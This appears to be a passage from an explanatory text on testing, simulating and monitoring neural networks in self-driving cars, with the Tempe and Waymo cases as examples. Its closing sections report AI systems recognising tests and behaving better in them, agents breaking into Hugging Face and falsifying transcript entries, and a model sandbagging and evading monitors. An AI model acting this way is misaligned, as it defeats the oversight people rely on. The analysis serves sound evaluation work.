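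Another approach replaces the camera with a model of it. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a second network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for variations in the scene. The property can then be written as a formula that uses the distance, and the verification program treats the two networks as one. The proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce from the chosen ranges of those numbers, so it does not cover a vehicle at night if the generator never produces one.

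Cheng and colleagues treat the training data as part of the specification. They propose checking the data, for example to make sure it contains no risky driving, and also proving that the network follows the rules people can write down. This divides the work sensibly, but, like tracing requirements to the data, it does not show what the network learned.

The engineers could prove a property of those motion predictors because the inputs were quantities such as the positions and speeds of other vehicles, so "there is a vehicle on the left" is a condition on a few numbers. In a car that relies on cameras, another network has to supply those numbers. If that network fails to detect a vehicle on the left, the motion predictor receives numbers that describe a free lane, and it can steer left without violating the proven property.

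## What testing and simulation can show

Proofs about single networks do not show how often a whole car makes mistakes, so engineers also have to run the complete system and count the mistakes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes testing as a complement to proof, one that takes less computation and works on much larger networks but gives no guarantee. Testing can still support a statistical bound on the failure rate, and more trials make that bound tighter.

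### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose that a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. If engineers observe no misses, they can rule out any p for which such a clean run would have been unlikely. The usual limit for "unlikely" is 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p) ≈ 3 / p
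```

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100, engineers need 299 encounters without a miss, and the approximation gives 300. If they observe one miss, they need about 4.7/p encounters in total.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true rate were p or higher, a clean run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the detector is good enough, which would also depend on how good such detectors usually are.

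The same rule works for failures per hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that a critical aircraft function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about 342 years to log that many hours. Aircraft makers rely heavily on other evidence, including the traced development process that DO-178C requires, and a neural network lacks much of that evidence.

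### Why failures of a network strain the rule

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the system does not change, and that somebody notices every failure. Most of these assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, but far fewer independent trials. A pedestrian who is in view for four seconds appears in 120 nearly identical pictures, and a detector that misses the pedestrian in the first will probably miss them in most of the others. Engineers should therefore count encounters rather than pictures, though encounters on the same street may also resemble one another.

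Failures also cluster in particular conditions. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in fog and none otherwise. After 30,000 encounters in a region without fog, the rule correctly supports a miss rate below one in 10,000 for that region. In a coastal town where a fifth of encounters happen in fog, the rate is one in 500, which is 20 times that limit. If the engineers had known that fog mattered, 300 foggy encounters would probably have exposed the problem. In ordinary software, they might find the relevant condition by reading the code, but a network has no line of code for fog.

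The count of driving hours has to restart after each retraining. Networks that differ only in their random seed can handle unusual images quite differently, so hours driven with version 11 are weak evidence about version 12. A carmaker that retrains every month to fix a fault will never collect 3 billion hours on one version.

### A statistical certificate for a braking system

Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify networks with statistical bounds. An authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and a range of disturbances, such as glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The developer then takes photographs that the network classifies correctly and runs a program called RoMA on each:

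1. It makes many copies of the photograph with random disturbances from the agreed range.
2. It records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer on each copy.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, transforming them first if necessary.
4. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.

A second program, gRoMA, averages the results for a category such as "pedestrian detected" and adds a margin of error. The network passes if the total stays below the authority's limit. For an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl set this limit at one failure in a billion operating hours.

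The proposal works without access to the weights, and an assessor can repeat the same test after every update. It also requires someone to state an acceptable failure rate publicly, which Levy and Perl say no major AI regulation currently does.

The limit they choose is far out of reach for their own method, however. They take the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any independent values between 0 and 1. For a margin t and a confidence of 1 − α, it requires

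```
n = ln(1/α) / (2·t²)
```

Because the margin is squared, a limit 10 times stricter requires 100 times as many photographs. The table compares this with the simple rule, assuming an estimated failure rate of zero.

| Limit to show with 95% confidence | Trials without a failure (3/p) | Photographs under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 million |
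| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion billion |

Levy and Perl want 99% confidence, which raises the last number to 2.3 billion billion. They note that the inequality is conservative and that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the figure. With a million photographs, the margin alone would be about 0.15%, so the strictest limit a network could meet would be roughly one in 660.

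The bell curve is used to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, so the check in step 3 cannot test the part of the curve that the certificate depends on. A one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations above the average, and 10,000 copies of a photograph would usually contain nothing more than four above it. If one disturbance in a million caused a failure in a way the curve did not capture, 10,000 copies would miss it 99% of the time, and the estimated failure rate could be a thousand times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

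The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from small networks whose exact failure rates a slower program can calculate. RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the slower program took hours. This is encouraging for networks that fail a few percent of the time, but it is not evidence that RoMA can accurately estimate failure rates near one in a billion.

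The certificate also does not count pedestrians whom the network misses in undisturbed photographs, because gRoMA starts from photographs that the network classified correctly. A detector that missed one pedestrian in ten could pass if its correct answers were stable. In addition, gRoMA calculates a failure rate per disturbed photograph, while the limit is per hour. Levy and Perl weight each type of disturbance by how often it occurs, but they do not show how to convert one rate into the other.

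The paper concludes that the procedure produces "a concrete, auditable certificate" for the braking system, but its case study contains no measurements. For now, the method is better suited to modest limits on failure rates, such as one failure in 100 under a specified kind of sensor noise.

### Counting the nodes that a test set activates

If engineers cannot run enough tests for a strict bound, they can at least try to choose informative ones. For ordinary code, they would measure how much of the program the tests exercise, for example with MC/DC. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced a similar measure for networks, which they called neuron coverage:

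```
node coverage = number of nodes above a threshold t on at least one test
                / number of all nodes
```

In most of the systems tested in the DeepXplore paper, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the nodes. The paper's tool, also called DeepXplore, therefore searches for inputs that activate more. It starts with several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It then uses gradients to change the input in small steps until one network disagrees with the others and previously inactive nodes become active.

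DeepXplore compares how several networks respond to the same picture, so people don't have to label every picture. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a road picture but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, on average one per second on a laptop, but it would miss any error that all the compared networks share.

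These results show that the search finds errors, but not that node coverage is a good measure of a test set. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In a six-node example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. Full coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the nodes, and reports wrong behaviour even after coverage had reached 100%. The faulty counting network with reversed output weights likewise passed tests that activated both of its hidden nodes.

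Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage makes a better test set. They generated 2,095 sets, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that read digits, classified photographs or steered a car. They made the images with attack programs, which alter a picture slightly to make a network fail, and added a term that raises coverage. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three qualities.

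| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| How many images made the network fail | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How realistic the images were | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is strong evidence against generating tests by maximising coverage, but weaker evidence about using coverage to describe tests that engineers collect in other ways. The added term pulls the activations in a layer towards their average, which competes with the attack's aim of making the network fail. Part of the loss may therefore come from this way of raising coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against using coverage as the goal, and don't call it useless.

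*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found because of the attack-like search. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which a coverage-guided method was less effective than a gradient-guided one at both finding defects and making networks more robust.

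To improve the measure, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023. It has no threshold and instead measures how widely activations vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this creates a new problem, because adding tests can lower coverage. If two tests give a node activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

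Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives a score of 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. In the opposite order, the score starts at 100 and stays there, because 5 and −5 would lower it and are ignored. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test photographs 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that over 89% of the total came from the last layer, so the score is a poor measure of how well the rest of the network has been tested.

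Kim and colleagues recommend judging a coverage measure by how it responds to test sets that differ in their ability to reveal faults, including faults planted on purpose. They made 101 faulty versions of a network and compared two test sets. The original photographs exposed 44 of the faults, and slightly altered versions of them exposed 46. The alterations had not changed the original network's answers. The difference is tiny, but Yuan and colleagues' reasoning implies that the altered set should have done clearly worse.

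High coverage offers little reassurance, but low coverage can still be a useful warning, because tests cannot reveal errors caused by a node they never activate.

### How a driving simulation works

Engineers can also choose tests by what happens on the road instead of by what happens inside the network. Suppose that a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead. Staging this with a real person would be too dangerous, and waiting for it to happen would take too long. A simulator can run it thousands of times:

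```
repeat every 0.05 seconds:
    picture = camera model applied to the scene
    command = driving system applied to the picture
    move the car as the vehicle model predicts for that command
    move the pedestrian and the other traffic
until the scenario ends, then check the pass criteria
```

The engineers write the scenario, which specifies the road, the van, the pedestrian's path and the weather. The camera model turns the scene into the pixels a real camera would record, ideally including glare, blur and noise. The vehicle model calculates how the car responds to steering and braking.

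When a network steers a car, each command changes the next picture, which makes the system a closed loop. A test on recorded video is an open loop. If the network steers slightly to the left, the recording doesn't change, so engineers can't see whether the car would have drifted out of its lane or corrected itself. In a closed loop, small errors that look harmless in single pictures can build up, while the effect of an error in one picture may disappear when the network gets the next one right.

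Engineers need to choose a test's pass criteria as carefully as its scenario. A test that only requires "no collision" would pass a car that stops one centimetre from the pedestrian, or one that never moves. Engineers can add a minimum distance from the pedestrian, a limit on unnecessary braking and a requirement to complete the journey.

A simulator can show how much a fault in the network affects the car. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop once the brakes are on, plus the distance it covers before the network reacts.

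| Conditions | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Result with the pedestrian at 12 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.3 seconds | 9.25 metres | Stops 2.75 metres short |
| Fog | 0.7 seconds | 13.25 metres | Hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h |

Everything except the fog is the same in both runs, so the engineers know that the fog caused the collision. They can then change only the pedestrian's coat or only the van's position. On a real road, the light, the traffic and the pedestrian's path would all differ from one run to the next. The experiment doesn't identify the nodes responsible for the delay, but the engineers learn from it which pictures to compare when they look for those nodes.

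### From simulated scenarios to a failure rate

Since engineers fill a simulation with difficult cases, its raw failure rate is not the failure rate on the road. To convert it, they need to know how often each scenario occurs:

```
failures per hour = sum over all scenarios of
                    (occurrences per hour × share of runs that fail)
```

If the pedestrian behind the van appears once in 10,000 hours of driving and the car fails in 2 of 1,000 runs, this scenario adds about one failure in 5 million hours. To show that it adds less than one failure in a billion hours, the engineers would need to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 100,000 runs, which would take 300,000 independent runs without a failure. That many runs are feasible on a large set of computers, but 3 billion hours of driving on the road are not. Levy and Perl use the same kind of calculation to divide an allowed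 total risk among glare, scratches and noise.

This approach requires an estimate, based on real traffic, of how often pedestrians step out from behind vans, and a tenfold error in that estimate causes a tenfold error in the result. The 300,000 runs also have to differ in ways that could affect the outcome, because repeating a run with the same settings adds no information. Most importantly, a scenario that nobody thought of contributes zero to the sum, however dangerous it is.

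### Checking the simulator against real runs

The calculation also assumes that the simulated car behaves like the real one. Suppose the road is wet and the real car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, while the simulator still uses 8. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the simulated car stops in 9.25 metres and passes the test. The real car would need 13 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

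Engineers can check the simulator's parts separately. They can measure braking distances on a track and compare them with the vehicle model's predictions. To check the camera model, they can photograph a real scene, build the same scene in the simulator, and compare the network's outputs for the two pictures. A network can respond to small differences that people overlook, so asking people whether the simulated picture looks real is not enough. Engineers could also compare the network's activations, which might reveal a difference before it changes an output.

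The engineers then have to check the whole loop, because small errors in the parts can add up. They can repeat a random sample of the simulated scenarios on a test track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. If the simulator and the track agree on pass or fail in all 60 runs, the 3/p rule supports a disagreement rate below 5%. That is good enough for finding faults but far too loose for a claim about one failure in 100,000 runs. The engineers should also compare measurements such as the smallest distance to the dummy, since two runs can both pass while one comes much closer to failing.

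In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small self-driving model car with a detailed simulation of the same car. Some test results carried over to the physical car, but important differences remained. The study supports using simulation to decide which tests to repeat physically. Tests of a model car on a small track cannot show how large these differences would be for a full-sized car in traffic.

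On a test track, engineers can repeat a pedestrian crossing with a dummy, but not a motorway pile-up in a snowstorm. They therefore have the least evidence of the simulator's accuracy in some of the scenarios where they rely on it most.

### What the UN rules require of simulation

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers have to present a safety case and run a safety management system. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

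Simulation alone will not satisfy the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarizes the proposal for one of the two legal texts, lists virtual, track and real-world testing as parts of the validation. This combination makes sense because track and road tests can expose errors in the simulator, while the simulator can cover cases that are too rare or dangerous to test physically.

The rules leave much to the judgement of assessors. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes an approach based on safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures. At a meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. A fixed set of tests would be easier to enforce, but manufacturers could train their networks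 to pass it. Without fixed tests, two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same simulator.

Guidance could reduce such differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers frameworks for judging the credibility of simulation, with examples. It was still a draft in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a revised version for discussion that September.

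### Systems that can recognise a test

Suppose the car also has an assistant based on a language model. Such models can sometimes tell a test from real use, perhaps because test questions are unusually tidy or involve invented people. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished records of tests from records of ordinary use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. That model is now old, so current models may do better.

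Recognising a test is a problem only if the model also behaves differently when it does so, because the tests then no longer resemble real use. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 0.2% of all tests then reveal the fault. Under the 3/p rule, 300 tests without a failure count as evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, since a system with a 1% rate should pass all 300 only 5% of the time. This assistant would pass them all about 55% of the time.

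More tests would eventually reveal the fault because the assistant fails to recognise a fifth of them, but if it recognised them all, no number of tests would reveal it. Engineers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations, and they can check whether the model's answers change when they add or remove signs of a test. To find out whether the remaining difference between tests and real use matters, they would have to compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its behaviour towards drivers who are not testing it.

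## What records and monitors show about systems in use

Engineers use instrumentation in the car to record how an assistant behaves with real drivers, so that they can compare this with its behaviour in tests. The record can include situations that no test writer thought of, but it contains only what somebody decided to store.

### What a car can record and check

The simplest instrumentation records inputs and outputs, such as a car's camera images, steering angles and braking commands. An engineer can use these to establish what the car did and when, and to replay the images through a later version of the network. The recording doesn't show how the network got from an image to a command.

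Engineers can also record the activations, but storing them takes a lot of space. At four bytes per activation and 30 pictures a second, a layer of 1,000 nodes produces 432 megabytes an hour, and a network with a million nodes produces 432 gigabytes. Engineers rarely need to store all this, because the same weights and the same picture give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. If the company keeps the pictures and the exact version of the network, instead of overwriting it with the next version, engineers can recompute the activations after an accident and then ablate or patch nodes to look for a cause.

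A runtime monitor works while the car is driving and can sound an alarm, slow the car down, hand control to a simpler system or ask a person for help. Unlike a recorder, it can prevent an accident, but it can also cause one, for example by braking hard for no reason with a lorry behind. An assessor therefore needs to know the monitor's error rates as well as the network's.

### Flagging patterns that training never produced

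One kind of monitor checks whether the network is in a familiar state. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes how to build one after training:

1. Choose a layer and run the training pictures through the network.
2. For each picture, write down which nodes in the layer are on and which are off, as a row of ones and zeros.
3. Store the rows separately for each class, such as "pedestrian" or "clear road".
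4. Choose a distance γ, and also accept any row that differs from a stored one in at most γ places.
5. In use, compare each new row with the accepted rows for the class that the network has chosen, and raise an alarm if it is not among them.

Suppose the monitor watches six nodes and has stored two rows for "pedestrian":

```
stored rows:     1 1 0 1 0 0
                 1 1 0 0 0 0

new picture A:   1 1 0 1 1 0    1 place from the nearest row: accepted if γ = 1
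new picture B:   0 0 1 0 1 1    5 places from the nearest row: alarm
```

A larger γ reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar states through. With 40 nodes, each stored row makes the monitor accept 41 rows at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2. The data structure that holds the rows has a practical limit of about 200 nodes. In larger layers, the monitor can watch only the nodes that most influence the decision, which engineers identify using gradients.

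On-off patterns don't record how strong an activation is. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also describes a version that stores each node's lowest and highest values during training. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes another variant, which counts the nodes outside their usual bounds and raises an alarm when there are too many.

An alarm from any of these monitors means that the training data contained no similar case, but the network's decision may still be correct. The network can also be wrong when there is no alarm. For example, the counting network wrongly reports a disagreement when both sensors read 0.5, because its hidden nodes then have the same values (h1 = 1 and h2 = 0) as when one sensor reports an obstacle and the other a clear road. No monitor of the hidden layer could distinguish these cases, however precisely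 it measured the activations, but a simple check on the inputs would detect that a sensor had never read 0.5 before. Superposition can hide a problem in the same way, as when a pedestrian, a bus and fog together left a layer in the same state as an empty road.

### Training a probe to recognise known cases

If engineers know what they are looking for and have examples of it, they can train a probe. A linear probe is a single extra node that reads a layer's activations, h, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

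```
p = σ(w·h + b)        σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets w and b so that p is close to 1 for examples of the problem and close to 0 for the rest, and does not change the original network. For example, in a layer of two nodes with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, activations of (2, 1) give w·h + b = 1 and p = 0.73, while activations of (0.5, 1) give w·h + b = −1.25 and p = 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first case sets off an alarm.

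Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network's layers contain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's language model, traces how probes became safety monitors. A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed, while the usual alternative is to have another language model read the whole text. Newer probes smooth the scores over successive words or use sparse autoencoder features as input.

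A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, an engineer still has to change the activations and watch the output. A probe is also limited by its training examples, so one trained on planted lies may miss other kinds of lies.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a language model handles a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. A probe catches 90% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the others. It then finds 90 dangerous conversations and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones:

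```
true alarms          = 0.9 × 100         = 90
false alarms         = 0.001 × 999,900   ≈ 1,000
share that are true  = 90 / 1,090        ≈ 8%
```

Catching all 100 dangerous conversations would raise the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous to only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%. When the problem is rare, a developer therefore gains more from reducing false alarms than from raising the detection rate. AUC, the usual measure of a probe, doesn't show this because it summarizes performance over all thresholds. Two probes with the same AUC can produce very different numbers of false alarms at the strict threshold a company would have to use.

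A slower second check can remove most of the false alarms, and it examines only 1,090 conversations instead of a million. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if the same unusual wording causes errors in both.

In a car there is less time to check an alarm. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of pictures raises 108 false alarms an hour at 30 pictures a second. Engineers can require ten suspicious pictures in a row before it raises an alarm, but that takes a third of a second, during which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels more than 3 metres.

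Test results for probes in language models are mixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites work from 2025 in which probes reliably detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that in models with more than 410 million weights, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) at least as well as a probe. Adjusting activations did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested.

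The results may differ because the stakes of a conversation are visible in the user's words, while a model that gives a false answer may contain no sign that the answer is false. *Detection Without Correction* still suggests using probes where a system has to react before the first word appears, for instance to stop a medical answer or look up a source, and recommends combining them with the confidence score. Neither result includes the false-alarm rate on a product's real conversations at the threshold in use, which is the most important number for assessing that product.

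### The recorded seconds before the Tempe crash

A crash in 2018 shows what ordinary records can establish. On the evening of 18 March, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her.

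| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
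| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The labels came from the perception software, which combined data from lidar (a laser scanner), radar and cameras. The NTSB notes that developing automated driving relies on machine learning, but its account of this software describes the sensors and not the classifier's design. The system detected the woman in good time and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

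Rules the engineers had chosen turned the wrong labels into wrong predictions. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out where the object was heading. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. As a result, it represented a person walking across the road as a series of new objects, none of them moving into the car's path. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk and could predict such a crossing only from a continuous record of their positions.

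More rules applied once the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The system was also designed not to brake hard if its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. So 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other.

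The operator was supposed to make up for these limits. A camera facing her showed that she looked down about six seconds before impact and didn't look up until about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events. But the tablet's records showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and her phone's records showed a video streaming throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had installed the camera but rarely reviewed its videos.

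The dashboard video alone could have led to a different conclusion. In it, the road looks dark and the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably more than the video showed. The sensor data, the site visit and the video together gave a reliable account.

### What the Tempe records could not explain

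The records do not show why the labels kept changing. The NTSB says that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. The bicycle may have given the woman an unusual outline, the training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles at night, or the software may have switched which sensor it relied on. Each of these explanations would fit the table. To choose between them, engineers would have to rerun the stored sensor data through the same software, change one thing at a time and, if the classifier was a neural network, examine its activations.

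After the crash, Uber simulated it with a version of the software from September 2018. This version correctly labelled the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is evidence that the new version could handle the situation. But Uber had changed both the perception software and the rules for predicting paths, so the simulation does not show which change allowed the car to brake in time, or why the old version had failed.

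The rules were much easier to diagnose and repair. Engineers could read that the software discarded old positions, see how this had contributed to the crash, and change it. Uber made that change, added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and removed the one-second delay. The Volvo's own braking system now stays on in the newer test cars. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with this system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a track test with a dummy supported the result.

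A monitor that read only the system's outputs could also have slowed the car when the label of an object ahead changed several times in three seconds, even if nobody knew why the label was changing. Whether this would be practical depends on how often labels change on harmless trips. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company's engineers could have tested the monitor on past recordings and counted its false alarms.

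### A recall and the question of whether the fix held

A 2025 recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, shows how monitoring a fleet can reveal a fault that appears only in use. In the United States, vehicles must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. Some Waymo taxis stopped, then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

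A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move. The feature had not changed, so a test of the new prediction method alone could have missed the fault.

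| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new software is in wide use |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and identify the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this fault. Its monitoring worked in the sense that engineers noticed a rising rate and traced it to one software change. Outsiders also collected evidence. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses. Education Week (2026) reports that the district documented 23 illegal passes and that its spokesperson said they continued after the recall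 and the software update.

Not all of these later cases show that the correction failed. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the new software. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026, in which the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The software had referred an uncertain case to a person, as a good monitor should, so this looks like a different fault from the one in the recall, although the NTSB's account is preliminary and leaves the cause open.

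Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argues that two of Waymo's fixes have failed and asks how anyone outside the company can know whether a fix has worked. By his rough estimate, Waymo's cars break school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Waymo's safety chief, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), says the cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Both figures could be right, because a car can break a rule many times without hitting anyone.

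Koopman's question is a good one even if the January case had a separate cause, because the danger to passengers and children is the same. A list of incidents can't answer it, because the count also depends on how many cars are on the road and how many school buses they meet. Outsiders would need the number of encounters with stopped buses before and after the correction. If the old software had driven on in one encounter out of 200, it would take about 600 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the new software was better. Waymo's cars could collect this evidence on ordinary school days, and others could check the claim if Waymo published it.

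### Records that the system can influence

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, might try to mislead the people who read their logs, which a car's driving software does not do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

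These records showed the order of events and that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were mainly trying to find out how their test would be scored.

Other questions remained open. The records lacked a small part of the activity, and the three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, which made mistakes. One of the models involved in the incident did much of this analysis, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. All the falsification they found was small in scale, but they note that more ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. METR wants outside investigators to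 be able to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They would need more than the records for the same reason as at Tempe, where the log showed which labels the software chose but not why it chose them.

Written reasoning has been one of the most useful records of what a language model is doing, because people can read it without interpreting activations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that this record had become less reliable. Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than the previous model and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely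 from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do but not how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text.

The change makes other measurements harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, which OpenAI presents as progress. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90. If the newer model gets 45 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with a monitor that catches only 45%. OpenAI's other tests suggest that the newer model behaves better, but the number of flags alone is not enough to establish that.

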